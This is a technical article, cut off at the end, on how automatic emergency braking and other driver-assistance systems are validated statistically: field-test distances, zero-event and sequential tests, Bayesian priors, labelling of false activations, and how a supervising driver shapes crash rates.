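# Statistical Validation of Driver-Assistance Systems and Its Limits in Open Traffic

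## Driver-assistance systems and what it means to validate them

Driver-assistance systems support a driver who remains responsible for driving. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen gap to the car in front, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car when a crash is imminent and the driver has braked too weakly or not at all. Mistakes by these systems can hurt people, so a manufacturer needs evidence before sale that dangerous mistakes will be rare enough. Much of that evidence has traditionally come from field operational tests, in which test drivers cover a planned distance in real traffic and engineers count the system's dangerous errors. From that count, the manufacturer infers how often the system will err in customers' hands.

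AEB is the usual worked example for this inference. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, made it compulsory in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), and estimated that about 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of it. AEB addresses rear-end crashes, and US police recorded nearly 2.2 million of these involving light vehicles in 2019, with 1,798 deaths.

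### How automatic emergency braking works

A production system monitors the road ahead with a camera, a radar or both. It normally warns the driver first, brakes by itself if the driver does not respond, and adds braking force if the driver presses the pedal too lightly. Its software must turn sensor readings into a decision within a second or two. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) built a deliberately simple AEB at the Technical University of Darmstadt whose steps are easy to follow.

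1. *Object detection.* The system registers every road user whose centre lies within a 60-degree field of view reaching 200 metres ahead.
2. *Prediction.* It projects the paths of its own car and of the others up to five seconds forward, from their present position, speed, acceleration and rate of turn.
3. *Collision detection.* If two projected outlines touch, the software records a predicted collision. It passes the prediction on only when it persists for more than 0.3 seconds.
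4. *Decision.* The last step uses the time to collision, which at steady speed is the gap divided by the closing speed. Below 1.6 seconds the car brakes moderately; below 0.6 seconds it brakes as hard as it can.

For a car moving at 50 km/h towards a stationary one, those two thresholds correspond to distances of about 22 and 8 metres. The system therefore brakes in response to a forecast, which can be wrong even with flawless sensors because the other car may turn out of the way or the driver may already be about to steer around it.

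### False and missed activations

A false activation is an intervention when none was needed, and a missed activation is a failure to brake when the car should have. A missed activation fails to prevent a crash that was already coming, whereas a false one creates a new danger, chiefly for whoever is following close behind. Metal in the road surface is a known trigger, so the US test for false activations has the car drive over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US rule, requires the system's additional braking in that test to stay below 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

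Betschinske and Peters find three definitions of "needed" braking in the literature: the driver would have wanted it, the situation was objectively critical, or a collision would otherwise have happened. They adopted the third and ran their simple AEB over drone recordings of real traffic. After they removed incomplete and suspect recordings, 204 braking events remained. In 36 of them, the cars would have collided if the braking car's driver had held the same acceleration; the other 168 were false. That ratio can't be used to judge cars on sale, because the two researchers built their system for clarity and counted even very close passes as false. It does show how much can go wrong in prediction alone, since the system took positions from the recordings and had no real sensors that could err. Three people with a background in automotive engineering independently judged the events and gave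 identical overall ratings in 73 percent of cases. The error count, on which everything later depends, therefore already involves some judgement.

Both kinds of error depend on the same settings. A car that decelerates at 9 m/s² needs about 11 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so full braking that starts 8 metres from the obstacle, or about 0.6 seconds before impact, can only reduce the severity of the collision. If engineers raise the full-braking threshold to 1.6 seconds, the car can stop before reaching the obstacle, but the extra second also gives traffic more time to deviate from the system's prediction, in which case the car brakes hard unnecessarily. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes this pattern for pedestrians: earlier braking avoided more collisions, but thresholds set too high made systems hypersensitive.

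Manufacturers mostly tune AEB for an extremely small rate of false activations and accept more missed ones, according to *Vision Zero* (2019), a paper by engineers at the supplier Mobileye. (Mobileye was arguing for a gentler, earlier kind of braking, so it had a reason to stress the missed activations.) Measurements on one recent design show a similar pattern. In trials with traffic crossing the vehicle's path, *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports unneeded braking in 799 of 71,497 harmless cases, or 1.12 percent, and no braking in 24.20 percent of the collisions that the system could have avoided. The system brakes only after a threat persists over several consecutive sensor scans, which reduces false alarms but delays braking in real emergencies. Better sensors or better prediction can reduce both errors at once, but with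 the hardware and software fixed, reducing one error usually increases the other.

### Who is driving

A system that misses a quarter of avoidable collisions can still be worth having if a human is driving. The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and only the boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters here. Systems up to level 2 are assistance systems, which means that a human supervises the road at all times, even if the car steers and controls its speed. AEB is at level 0 because SAE treats it as limited to warnings and momentary assistance, as *Intelligent Momentary Assisted Control for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2021) notes. Systems at level 3 and above, called driverless here, drive without human supervision while engaged, though at level 3 they do so only within set limits and with a person ready to take over on request.

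A driver-assistance function is limited in scope, and the driver supervises it continuously. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and other engineers at the supplier Bosch point out that the makers of an autonomous system take over the responsibility for hazardous situations that the human operator used to carry.

### Meeting a specification and being safe enough

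Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is safe enough for its real use. In the Darmstadt example, an engineer verifies the last step by confirming that full braking starts when the time to collision falls below 0.6 seconds. Validating that step means finding out whether 0.6 seconds is a good threshold on real roads, with real drivers following behind. Poddey and colleagues locate the difficulty in the specification itself, which reduces an endlessly varied reality to a finite list of requirements. Wherever an assumption behind that list is false, the system can meet its specification and still be dangerous.

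Standard No. 127 illustrates the gap between the two. To pass, a car approaching a stopped vehicle at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h must avoid contact without help from the driver. The eCFR text also requires a dry, even track, with no rain or fog, no driving towards a low sun, no bridge or sign overhead, and no stray objects within 7.4 metres of either side of the path. These conditions make the test repeatable, as a regulator needs, but they exclude much of what confuses sensors. The trade magazine Land Line reports in *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* that truck drivers have complained to NHTSA about shadows triggering their brakes.

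Even the specification for automatic emergency braking is hard to meet. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Poor performance in low light is serious because 77 percent of US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, by NHTSA's figures.

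### Broken parts and wrong judgements

Two recalls from 2026 involved vehicles that braked for no good reason, but the causes were different. Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks because the radar software did not save its settings correctly. It fell back on a default that placed the radar further left than it really was, so the system could mistake objects in the left lane for obstacles in the truck's own lane, according to Land Line. This was a fault, meaning that something did not work as designed. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, deals with hazards caused by such faults.

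Hyundai's recall covered more than 421,000 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles. The company traced the sudden braking to camera software that its engineers had "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes, according to *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* on the consumer site CarComplaints. It found 376 reports over eighteen months, including four of crashes in which a following vehicle struck the Hyundai from behind. On that account, the software worked as designed, but its criteria were wrong for some traffic. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. Engineers call the shortcoming a functional insufficiency.

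The line between a malfunction and a working system's misreading of the road can blur in practice, since a repair shop fixes either with a software update, but it matters a great deal for testing. US law requires an AEB system to monitor itself for malfunctions and light a warning lamp when it detects one. Such a self-check is unlikely to detect a problem when a working system misreads the road. Manufacturers may discover that weakness only when a car encounters a situation that exposes it, which is a large part of why they drive test cars so far.

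### One situation and the average over all driving

A car that responds very badly to a child stepping out from behind a parked van can still have a low accident rate if it rarely encounters that situation. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, call the risk in a single scenario "microscopic" and the average risk to society, such as the number of fatal accidents over all the driving done, "macroscopic". Track tests and simulated scenarios address microscopic risk, while field tests estimate macroscopic risk. In their AEB example, taken from ISO 21448, the hazardous behaviour to be counted is unneeded braking, because it can cause rear-end collisions that are neither harmless nor generally controllable.

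An average depends on the mix of driving it is calculated from. In Betschinske and Peters's experiment with drone recordings, the simple AEB never fired in 35,961 km of driving on motorway stretches. It produced 14 usable braking events in 20,776 km at motorway exits and 169 in 602 km at urban intersections, or about one every 3.6 km. The average across all the recordings is about one event per 234 km, which is not close to the rate in any of these places.

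Manufacturers therefore state a system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they design it. One example would be German motorways in daytime. Stating a domain reduces the conditions to consider but doesn't make them finite. Poddey and colleagues use the term "open context" for an environment whose relevant features nobody can fully list and where new ones appear over time. On city streets, for example, the arrival of rental electric scooters meant that drivers began to meet people who stand upright like pedestrians and move at the speed of a bicycle. Test drives from a few years earlier could not have included them in realistic numbers. Which features are relevant also depends on the technology. Metal structures beside the road affect radar, but heat radiation may be irrelevant unless the car has a sensor that responds to it.

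### Four ways to test

On a test track, engineers stage a situation with dummy cars and mannequins and can repeat it closely. In simulation, a computer models the car and its surroundings, so engineers can run the same scene with and without the intervention. In recorded-data replay, new software processes sensor data from earlier drives, but its brake commands cannot change what the recorded car did. In a field test, the system operates in real, unstaged traffic.

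Betschinske and Peters regard field tests on real roads as indispensable for finding unknown triggers of false braking, since tracks and simulations do not reproduce the full complexity of the road. Betschinske and colleagues, in work funded by the supplier Continental, reviewed the proposed ways of shortening field tests and found none that could fully replace them. Poddey and colleagues also want real-world driving as one source of evidence, but reject the idea that distance alone could validate an autonomous system in an open context. The disagreement matters in practice because a draft technical specification for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much real-world test driving for level 3 as for today's level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues observe that the usual calculation, applied to higher levels, requires distances that nobody could feasibly drive. This leaves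 open what a long test drive without a dangerous error proves, and for which systems.

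## How test kilometres become a statistical claim

Before testing begins, a manufacturer has to set an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the highest tolerable rate of harm. The validation target is the test result, usually a distance driven without incident, that engineers take to show that the system meets the criterion. In *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance*, an acceptance criterion is typically a number of deaths, injuries or cases of property damage over a given mileage, and the validation target is the mileage needed to show compliance.

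Annex C of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) includes a worked example for AEB. The annex is "informative", so manufacturers may use it as guidance but need not follow it. The earlier version (ISO, 2019) had a separate annex on acceptable false alarm rates in AEB. Betschinske and colleagues reconstructed the 2022 example step by step.

### From accident statistics to a tolerable rate

The hazardous behaviour in the example is unneeded braking. A manufacturer has to repeat the calculation for any other hazardous behaviour it is concerned about, because each needs its own criterion and target.

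The condition for unneeded braking is that AEB must not produce it more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, meaning that a safety system should prevent more harm than it causes. Manufacturers may argue on other grounds under ISO 21448, for example that the new system is at least as good as an established one, or that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably possible. Either way they need a benchmark. In the AEB example it is the average distance B between rear-end collisions:

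B = M / N

M is the distance that all vehicles cover in a year, and N is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. Both figures are uncertain, so the example uses the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible N. This makes human drivers look as safe as the data permit, so AEB has to meet a stricter requirement.

A safety factor makes the requirement stricter still. Suppose human drivers average 500,000 km between rear-end collisions and the manufacturer chooses a factor of 2. The acceptance criterion A is then one event per million km. These inputs are invented, but their scale is realistic. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) cites an estimate of 530,000 miles, or about 850,000 km, between police-reported crashes of all kinds in the United States. Engineers can add another factor, smaller than 1, to allow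 for rear-end collisions in the statistics that followed justified braking by a human.

The benchmark is too strict in one respect, because it compares braking events with collisions and not every unneeded braking event ends in one. Splitting harm into exposure, controllability and severity corrects for this. The benchmark is too lenient in another, because AEB can't prevent every rear-end collision that humans would cause, so a system that caused as many as humans do would do more harm than good. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a further correction for that.

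Engineers still derive targets this way. In *Mileage Accumulation Target Identification for Autonomous Emergency Braking System Validation*, Koralla, Ravjani and colleagues (2026) use Indian accident data for medium and heavy trucks to estimate the rate of frontal collisions that AEB should mitigate, then convert that rate into a test mileage at a stated confidence level. They do this for both accidents and deaths, since either can serve as the measure of safety.

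### The zero-event test

To convert a tolerable event rate into a test distance, we need a model of how events occur. The example uses the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. It assumes that the rate is constant, so the expected number of events grows in proportion to distance. It also assumes that events are independent, meaning one doesn't change the chance of another, and that two never happen at the same instant.

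Take a system whose true rate is exactly A, and cut the test distance τ into n very short stretches. Each stretch contains an event with probability Aτ/n, so all n are clean with probability (1 − Aτ/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches e^(−Aτ), which is the chance that a system right at the limit gets through the whole test by luck. The manufacturer chooses a small number α as the highest chance it will accept, and solves for the distance:

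τ = −ln(α) / A

If A is one event per million km and α is 5 percent, the test must cover 3.0 million km without an unneeded braking event. Engineers call this 95 percent confidence. For 99 percent confidence, the distance is 4.6 million km. The required distance is proportional to the safety factor.

A test can also permit some events if the manufacturer fixes the number k in advance. The chance of k or fewer events must then stay below α at the limiting rate:

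e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵏ/k!) ≤ α, where λ = Aτ

For k = 1 and α = 5 percent, the solution is λ = 4.74, or 4.7 million km with at most one event.

The required test distance depends strongly on the confidence level, for which ISO 21448 prescribes no minimum. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard's example uses 67 percent, at which a system right at the limit passes one time in three. They write that moving from 67 to 99 percent multiplies the distance by 4.6. Their formula gives a factor of about 4.2, since the distances in the case above are 1.11 and 4.61 million km. A factor of 4.6 would fit a starting point of 63 percent, where the distance is 1/A.

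### How well the assumptions fit driving

The simple Darmstadt AEB braked every few kilometres at urban intersections and never on motorway stretches. Even when the rate varies like this, the total count follows a Poisson distribution if the mix of roads is fixed and events are independent. Its rate is the average over the mix, which applies to customers only if they drive the same mix. Morton and colleagues assume that testing covers the operational design domain uniformly, and warn that a test which favours some scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions.

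The system also has to stay the same throughout the test. If engineers change the software two million km into a three-million-km test, the last million km provide little evidence about the old version, and the earlier results may be of little use for judging the new one.

Failures are independent only if the system and its environment both have what Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, call a sufficiently short memory. They think this assumption is reasonable when failures are very far apart. It does not hold if, for example, one overhead sign triggers braking in every test car that passes under it.

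### What the test costs a good system

The zero-event test often fails systems that are better than required. Suppose a system is twice as good as required, with one unneeded braking event per two million km. Over 3.0 million km it produces 1.5 events on average, so its chance of producing none and passing is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent. A system ten times as good as required passes 74 percent of the time. In general, a system m times as good as required passes with probability α^(1/m), where α is one minus the confidence level. A higher confidence level therefore lowers a good system's chance of passing. At 99 percent confidence, the system that is twice as good as required passes only 10 percent of the time.

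A test that allows some events requires more distance, but a good system is more likely to pass it. The table applies the formula for k events to the same acceptance criterion of one event per million km. The last two columns refer to the test at 95 percent confidence.

| Events allowed | Distance at 95% confidence (million km) | Distance at 99% confidence (million km) | Pass rate if twice as good as required | Pass rate if ten times as good |
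|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 46% | 99% |
| 9 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 73% | over 99% |

A manufacturer that plans the shortest possible test is therefore relying on its system being far better than the criterion requires. If the system is only somewhat better, it will probably fail the test and the manufacturer will have to pay for another.

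### What 95 percent confidence means

The 95 percent describes the test procedure. If many systems exactly at the limit took the test, at most 5 percent would pass, and worse systems would pass less often. Passing a system that is not good enough is a type I error, and failing one that is good enough is a type II error. The zero-event test keeps the type I error rate at or below α but does not bound the type II error rate.

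The probability that a passing system is good enough also depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, so the result doesn't mean that this probability is 95 percent. Suppose ninety of a hundred systems are just over the limit and ten are twice as good as required. About 4.5 of the ninety will pass by luck, along with about 2.2 of the ten. Two thirds of the systems that passed are then too dangerous, even though the test worked as designed. Betschinske and colleagues make the general point that the test limits how often bad systems pass but doesn't establish how good a particular system is.

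Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating a system's required failure probability as its actual one merely because 99 percent confidence sounds close to certainty. They encountered this misreading in the assessment of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software's failure probability had to be below one in a thousand demands, which 4,603 demands without a failure would show at 99 percent confidence. The remaining 1 percent covers all higher failure probabilities, up to a system that always fails, and the test result doesn't show how that 1 percent is distributed among them.

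### Why a failed test cannot simply continue

Suppose the single event comes at kilometre 2.8 million. The engineers know that one event in 4.7 million km would also have satisfied the formula, so they are tempted to drive another 1.9 million. This would be fine if they had planned the longer test from the start, but deciding on it after the failure gives the system two chances to pass. A system right at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing at 3.0 million km and a further 2.6 percent chance of passing at 4.7 million, or 7.6 percent in total. Allowing another extension, to 6.3 million km with two events, raises the total to 9.4 percent.

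This practice, called optional stopping, inflates the type I error even when everyone acts in good faith. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that the conventional test doesn't permit an extension. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the manufacturer must modify the system and then start a new test.

Littlewood and Wright point out that if the test is restarted after every failure, any system will eventually pass, even without repairs. In the case above, a system right at the limit is more likely than not to pass at least once in fourteen attempts. Repairs are supposed to prevent this, but a repair may remove a fault that contributed very little to the error rate, or introduce a new one. Starting again also discards what the failed test revealed. An event after 50,000 km is stronger evidence of a high error rate than one after 2.9 million km, so it seems odd to set the same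 requirement for the next test in both cases.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald designed a test that lets engineers check the data continuously. They compare two hypotheses, for example that the system has the limiting rate A and that it has half that rate. At every point they calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed events are under one hypothesis than under the other. The system passes if the ratio favours the lower rate strongly enough, and fails if it favours A strongly enough. Otherwise the test cars keep driving.

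In this example, A is again one event per million km, and the test has a 5 percent risk of passing a system at the limit and a 20 percent risk of failing one that is twice as good. The system passes after 5.5 million km if there has been no event. Each event adds about 1.4 million km to that distance, but the test does not have to start again. Three events within the first million km fail the system.

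The 5.5 million km is nearly twice the distance of the zero-event test, but the two aren't quite comparable, because a system that is twice as good would fail the shorter test 78 percent of the time. A conventional test with error rates similar to those of the sequential test would take 19.4 million km and permit up to twelve events. By Wald's approximations, the sequential test needs about 12 million km on average for the same system, so it can save a lot of driving for a manufacturer that wants good systems to pass reliably.

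Betschinske and colleagues asked whether the sequential test could also lower the minimum distance, and found that it rarely does. At 99 percent confidence, the minimum falls below that of the zero-event test only if the risk of failing a good system exceeds about 92 percent. This figure depends on their choice to calculate the minimum at the first event. If the test may end before any event has occurred, the condition is less extreme. The minimum is then shorter only if the sequential test passes the good system less often than the zero-event test would. For a system ten times as good as required, at 95 percent confidence, that means a pass rate below 74 percent.

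Betschinske and colleagues are more critical of a published application by Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri (2024). *A Method for Determining Mileage Accumulation for Robustness Validation* uses Wald's test to decide how far to drive assistance systems before release. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it compares a system that is just acceptable with a worse one, using a seemingly arbitrary method to derive the worse value. The test then favours systems that are closer to the acceptable value than to the worse one. If the risk of rejecting the acceptable system is set at 5 percent, a system exactly at the limit passes 95 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent under the zero-event test. Systems slightly over the limit pass almost as often. The resulting test distances are shorter, but they give a weaker guarantee. To guarantee that substandard systems rarely pass, both hypotheses must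 be at least as strict as the acceptance criterion.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian statistics gives a probability that the system is good enough, but it requires an assumption about the error rate before the test. The engineer expresses this assumption as a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible error rates, and then updates it with the test data to obtain a posterior distribution.

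A gamma distribution with parameters a and b is the convenient prior for Poisson events. Morton and colleagues show that updating it after k events over a distance d only requires replacing a with a + k and b with b + d. The prior works like earlier test experience, with b as the distance already driven. The probability that the true rate is below A is the share of the posterior distribution that lies below A.

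A flat prior treats every rate as equally likely and corresponds to a = 1 and b = 0. After a distance τ without an event, the probability that the rate is below A is 1 − e^(−Aτ). Setting this equal to 1 − α gives τ = −ln(α)/A, the same formula as before. Betschinske and colleagues trace the formula in ISO 21448 to Littlewood and Wright, who derived it in 1997 from a Poisson process with a flat prior. Under that prior, a tester who has seen 3.0 million kilometres without an event may say that the system has a 95 percent probability of meeting the criterion. This statement depends on the prior, which would have been badly wrong in the example of the hundred systems.

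The required distance also depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, is a common choice for people who want the data to dominate. It reduces the 3.0 million km to 1.9 million, and at 99 percent it reduces 4.6 million to 3.3 million. Betschinske and colleagues object that it puts relatively more weight on rates near zero, and recommend the flat prior until the field has a standard method for including other information. Their caution is reasonable, because the Jeffreys prior would remove over a million kilometres of testing on the basis of a mathematical convention, although the flat prior is also a convention. A prior that is flat over events per kilometre isn't flat over kilometres per event, so the result depends on which scale the engineer chooses. The Jeffreys prior gives consistent answers on either scale. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that no prior obviously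 represents ignorance.

A prior can also include real knowledge, such as experience with an earlier vehicle. If the manufacturer counted two million clean kilometres from a predecessor in full, b would start at two million and only one million kilometres would remain to be driven. This is justified only if the old kilometres apply to the new system, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small software changes can shift a system's behaviour significantly. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit this risk by using only a few prior claims that the manufacturer can defend and assuming the worst about the rest.

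Bayesian methods also treat a failed test differently. Under the flat prior, one event in 4.7 million km gives a 95 percent probability that the system meets the criterion, whether or not the engineers had planned to drive that far. Yet under the same policy of extending the test after one event, a system exactly at the limit passes 7.6 percent of the time. Both figures can be correct because the 95 percent is a degree of belief about one system, while the 7.6 percent is a frequency over many tests. Statisticians still argue about how far optional stopping harms Bayesian conclusions. Betschinske and colleagues take the practical view that anyone who wants to guarantee a maximum type I error has to account for the stopping rule, whether the calculation is Bayesian or frequentist.

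Littlewood and Wright use the Bayesian approach to decide how much testing a repaired system needs. With the figures above, an event after 500,000 km would leave 4.2 million km to drive, and an event after 2.9 million km would leave 1.8 million. They dislike the second result because a system that has just failed would face a shorter test than the original. They prefer to state the requirement as a prediction of how likely the system is to drive some future distance without an event. Under the flat prior, 3.0 million km without an event imply a 95 percent chance that the next 158,000 km will also be event-free. After one event, the total needed for the same prediction rises to 6.1 million km, so every retest is longer than the original test. A prediction is also easier to grasp than a confidence level. For example, after 3.0 million event-free kilometres, the chance of another 3.0 million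 without an event is one half.

Their model still assumes that a repair leaves the error rate unchanged. They defend this assumption as cautious when the repair succeeds, but admit that it isn't cautious enough when the repair raises the error rate.

### Deciding which activations were false

All these calculations assume that the number of events is known, but someone has to decide whether the braking was needed for each activation in a field test. Unlike in simulation, engineers can't rerun a road scene without the intervention, and braking by the driver or the system may have changed the outcome.

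The usual method is to have people review the recordings, which is slow and expensive. Betschinske and Peters describe how it can also go wrong, even with agreed criteria. A reviewer who doesn't know which object triggered the system may approve of its reaction to a "ghost object" that never existed, because the scene looked dangerous for another reason.

Their alternative is the rule that sorted the 204 Darmstadt braking events. A computer can apply it without human judgement. The rule moves the car along its actual path at constant acceleration and checks whether the car would have touched the other road user in the recording. It assumes that the driver would not have swerved and that the other road user would not have reacted. These assumptions are plausible over a few seconds but not always true.

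The two researchers designed the rule to count doubtful cases as false activations, including very close passes and recordings too faulty to show whether the vehicles touched. They then compared the rule with the three reviewers of the Darmstadt experiment. On a five-point scale, the rule differed from the reviewers by an average of 0.31 points, and pairs of reviewers differed by 0.31 to 0.50 points. All three reviewers missed one of the 38 events in which the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, although they had been told to flag such events.

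Reviewers also disagreed with the rule about activations it classified as needed. In 21 of these 36 cases, at least one reviewer was neutral or opposed. In 18 of those 21, slightly less acceleration or very light braking would have prevented the collision, so an emergency intervention was arguably excessive. Betschinske and Peters propose measuring how hard the car would have had to brake, and advise against replacing human reviewers with the current version of the rule.

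The definition of a false activation can change the count more than any disagreement between reviewers. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) examines 123 braking events recorded on buses. It counts an activation as false if the time to collision was above a threshold of at least 1.4 seconds, or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the activation. This definition gives 63 false activations, while either condition alone gives 42 and requiring both gives 21. The driver condition is questionable on its own, because a driver who doesn't brake may be inattentive, which is when AEB should act. The choice of definition therefore changes the error rate by a factor of three on the same recordings, while moving from 95 to 99 percent confidence changes the required distance by a factor of about 1.5.

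Labelling errors also weaken the guarantee directly. If reviewers label one in five false activations as justified, the count drops by a fifth on average, and a system right at the limit passes the 3.0-million-km test 9 percent of the time instead of 5. Restoring the original guarantee would take about 3.7 million km. The opposite error can make a good system fail, because a zero-event test ends once a reviewer labels a single justified intervention as false.

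## How the supervising driver makes the required distance attainable

In the AEB example above, the manufacturer compared unneeded braking events directly with collisions, and a tolerable rate of one per million km led to test distances of a few million km. If the acceptance criterion refers to serious injuries or deaths, the tolerable rate is so low that the same formula gives hundreds of millions of km. Makers of assistance systems can still reach a practical distance because most errors don't hurt anyone. They count errors, estimate what share leads to harm, and set the test distance accordingly. That share is small partly because drivers correct many errors in time.

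### From a braking error to an injury

Annex C of ISO 21448 divides the path from hazardous behaviour to harm into exposure, controllability and severity, the same three factors that ISO 26262 uses to rate hazards caused by faults. Betschinske and colleagues write the relation as a product:

harm rate = P(severe | uncontrolled) × P(uncontrolled | exposed) × P(exposed | behaviour) × rate of the behaviour

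The vertical bar means "given". For unneeded braking, exposure means that another vehicle is following closely enough to be in danger. The situation is uncontrolled if nobody prevents the collision by braking, steering away or overriding the system. Severity is how often such a collision causes the kind of harm named in the acceptance criterion.

Suppose a manufacturer tolerates one serious injury per 100 million km. Suppose also that another vehicle is following closely in 20 percent of unneeded braking events, that 10 percent of those cases lead to a collision, and that 5 percent of the collisions cause a serious injury. Multiplying these rates gives one serious injury per thousand unneeded braking events, so the tolerable rate of unneeded braking is once per 100,000 km. At 95 percent confidence, the zero-event test then requires 300,000 km without unneeded braking, compared with 300 million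 km without a serious injury. Ten test cars that each cover 500 km a day would need two months for the shorter distance and 164 years for the longer one.

These factors are invented, but they illustrate how much human reactions reduce the test distance. If nobody could react to the braking, the controllability factor would be 1 and the test would take 3 million km. Human reactions shorten the test tenfold, and the other hundredfold reduction comes from cases where the road behind the car is empty or the collision causes little harm. The person who reacts here is mostly the driver behind, who would still be there if the braking car were driverless. The supervising driver matters far more when a system steers towards a barrier or fails to detect a stopped lorry, because often nobody else can correct the error.

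### Where the factors can mislead

Because the three factors are multiplied together, errors in them multiply too. If each factor is twice as large as the manufacturer assumed, one unneeded braking event in 125 causes a serious injury. A system that only just met the target of one event per 100,000 km would then cause serious injuries at eight times the tolerable rate. The test drive would not reveal this, because engineers counted only braking events and took the three factors from other sources.

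Betschinske and colleagues report several objections to the method by Putze and colleagues. One is that the formula treats exposure, controllability and severity as a simple sequence, although the same circumstances can affect more than one of them. Suppose half of the dangerous braking events happen on motorways, where 18 percent lead to a collision and 9 percent of collisions cause serious injury. The other half happen in towns, where the figures are 2 percent and 1 percent. An engineer who averages each factor separately gets 10 percent and 5 percent, or one serious injury per 200 dangerous events. The true figure is one per 122, because collisions on motorways are both more likely and more severe. The formula is still valid if the engineer measures severity only among collisions that follow from unneeded braking, but such collisions are rare and the data usually come from elsewhere.

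Putze and colleagues also note that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour. If unneeded braking and unneeded steering can both cause serious injuries, the manufacturer has to add up their contributions. If it splits the tolerable rate equally between the two and the three factors stay the same, each behaviour would need 600,000 km of error-free driving instead of 300,000, although the same test drive could serve for both.

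The objection that a system influences the traffic situations it encounters matters most for higher automation. Automatic emergency braking rarely acts, so it has little effect on the situations in which it might err. A system that controls the car continuously helps to create those situations. Adaptive cruise control, for example, sets the gap to the car in front, which determines how much time anyone has to correct a late reaction. Factors from an earlier system, or from human driving, may therefore be wrong for a new system. Putze and colleagues proposed a more detailed notation that includes these dependencies and the conditions that trigger the behaviour, but engineers still have to find the values to use in it.

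Betschinske and colleagues add that the calculation ignores the uncertainty in each factor. They consider this tolerable if the result is used as a refined threshold, since many accepted benchmarks also lack confidence limits. Their view seems too generous when a factor is as small as 0.001, because a few unrecognised cases could make it several times larger.

### What supervision hides

A system that steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision might make a dangerous error every 10,000 km. If the driver corrects 99.9 percent of these errors and every uncorrected error causes a crash, the car crashes once per 10 million km. That is about a twelfth as often as US drivers, based on the estimate of 850,000 km between police-reported crashes. Without the driver, a car with the same software would crash every 10,000 km, a thousand times as often as with supervision and about 85 times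 as often as US drivers.

A crash count can't show how much of the safety comes from the software. Over 3 million km this system would make about 300 dangerous errors, yet the chance of completing the distance without a crash is 74 percent. A much better system that makes one error per million km would have the same crash rate if its driver caught only nine in ten. Without drivers, the first system would crash a hundred times as often as the second.

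Developers of driverless systems therefore also record when a test driver takes over. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock explain that trained operators sit behind the wheel in almost all test drives and intervene when a failure seems imminent. Engineers then reconstruct what the car would have done without the intervention and whether it would have crashed. This recovers some of the information lost when the driver intervenes, but only as far as the reconstruction is accurate.

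The number of takeovers alone is a poor measure of how often the cars would crash without a supervising driver. California requires companies that test driverless systems on its roads to report these takeovers, called disengagements. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) analyses 528 of them from 51 months of testing by Waymo. Its best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement at the end of that period is 7,000 to 8,000 miles, or roughly 12,000 km. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that many disengagements have nothing to do with safety, so this estimate doesn't mean that the cars would have crashed that often.

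Zhao and colleagues warn that using the disengagement rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. It gives companies a reason to lower the rate without improving the car. For instance, a company could tell operators to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the test drives more dangerous. Engineers could draw a conclusion about safety from disengagements only if they knew how the software, the operators and any automatic safety functions changed over the same period.

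The operators also differ from customers. If a trained operator corrects 99.9 percent of a system's errors and an ordinary owner corrects 99 percent, the same car crashes ten times as often after sale as in testing. The controllability factor for assistance systems therefore has to describe the drivers who will use the car.

### Drivers who rely on a good system

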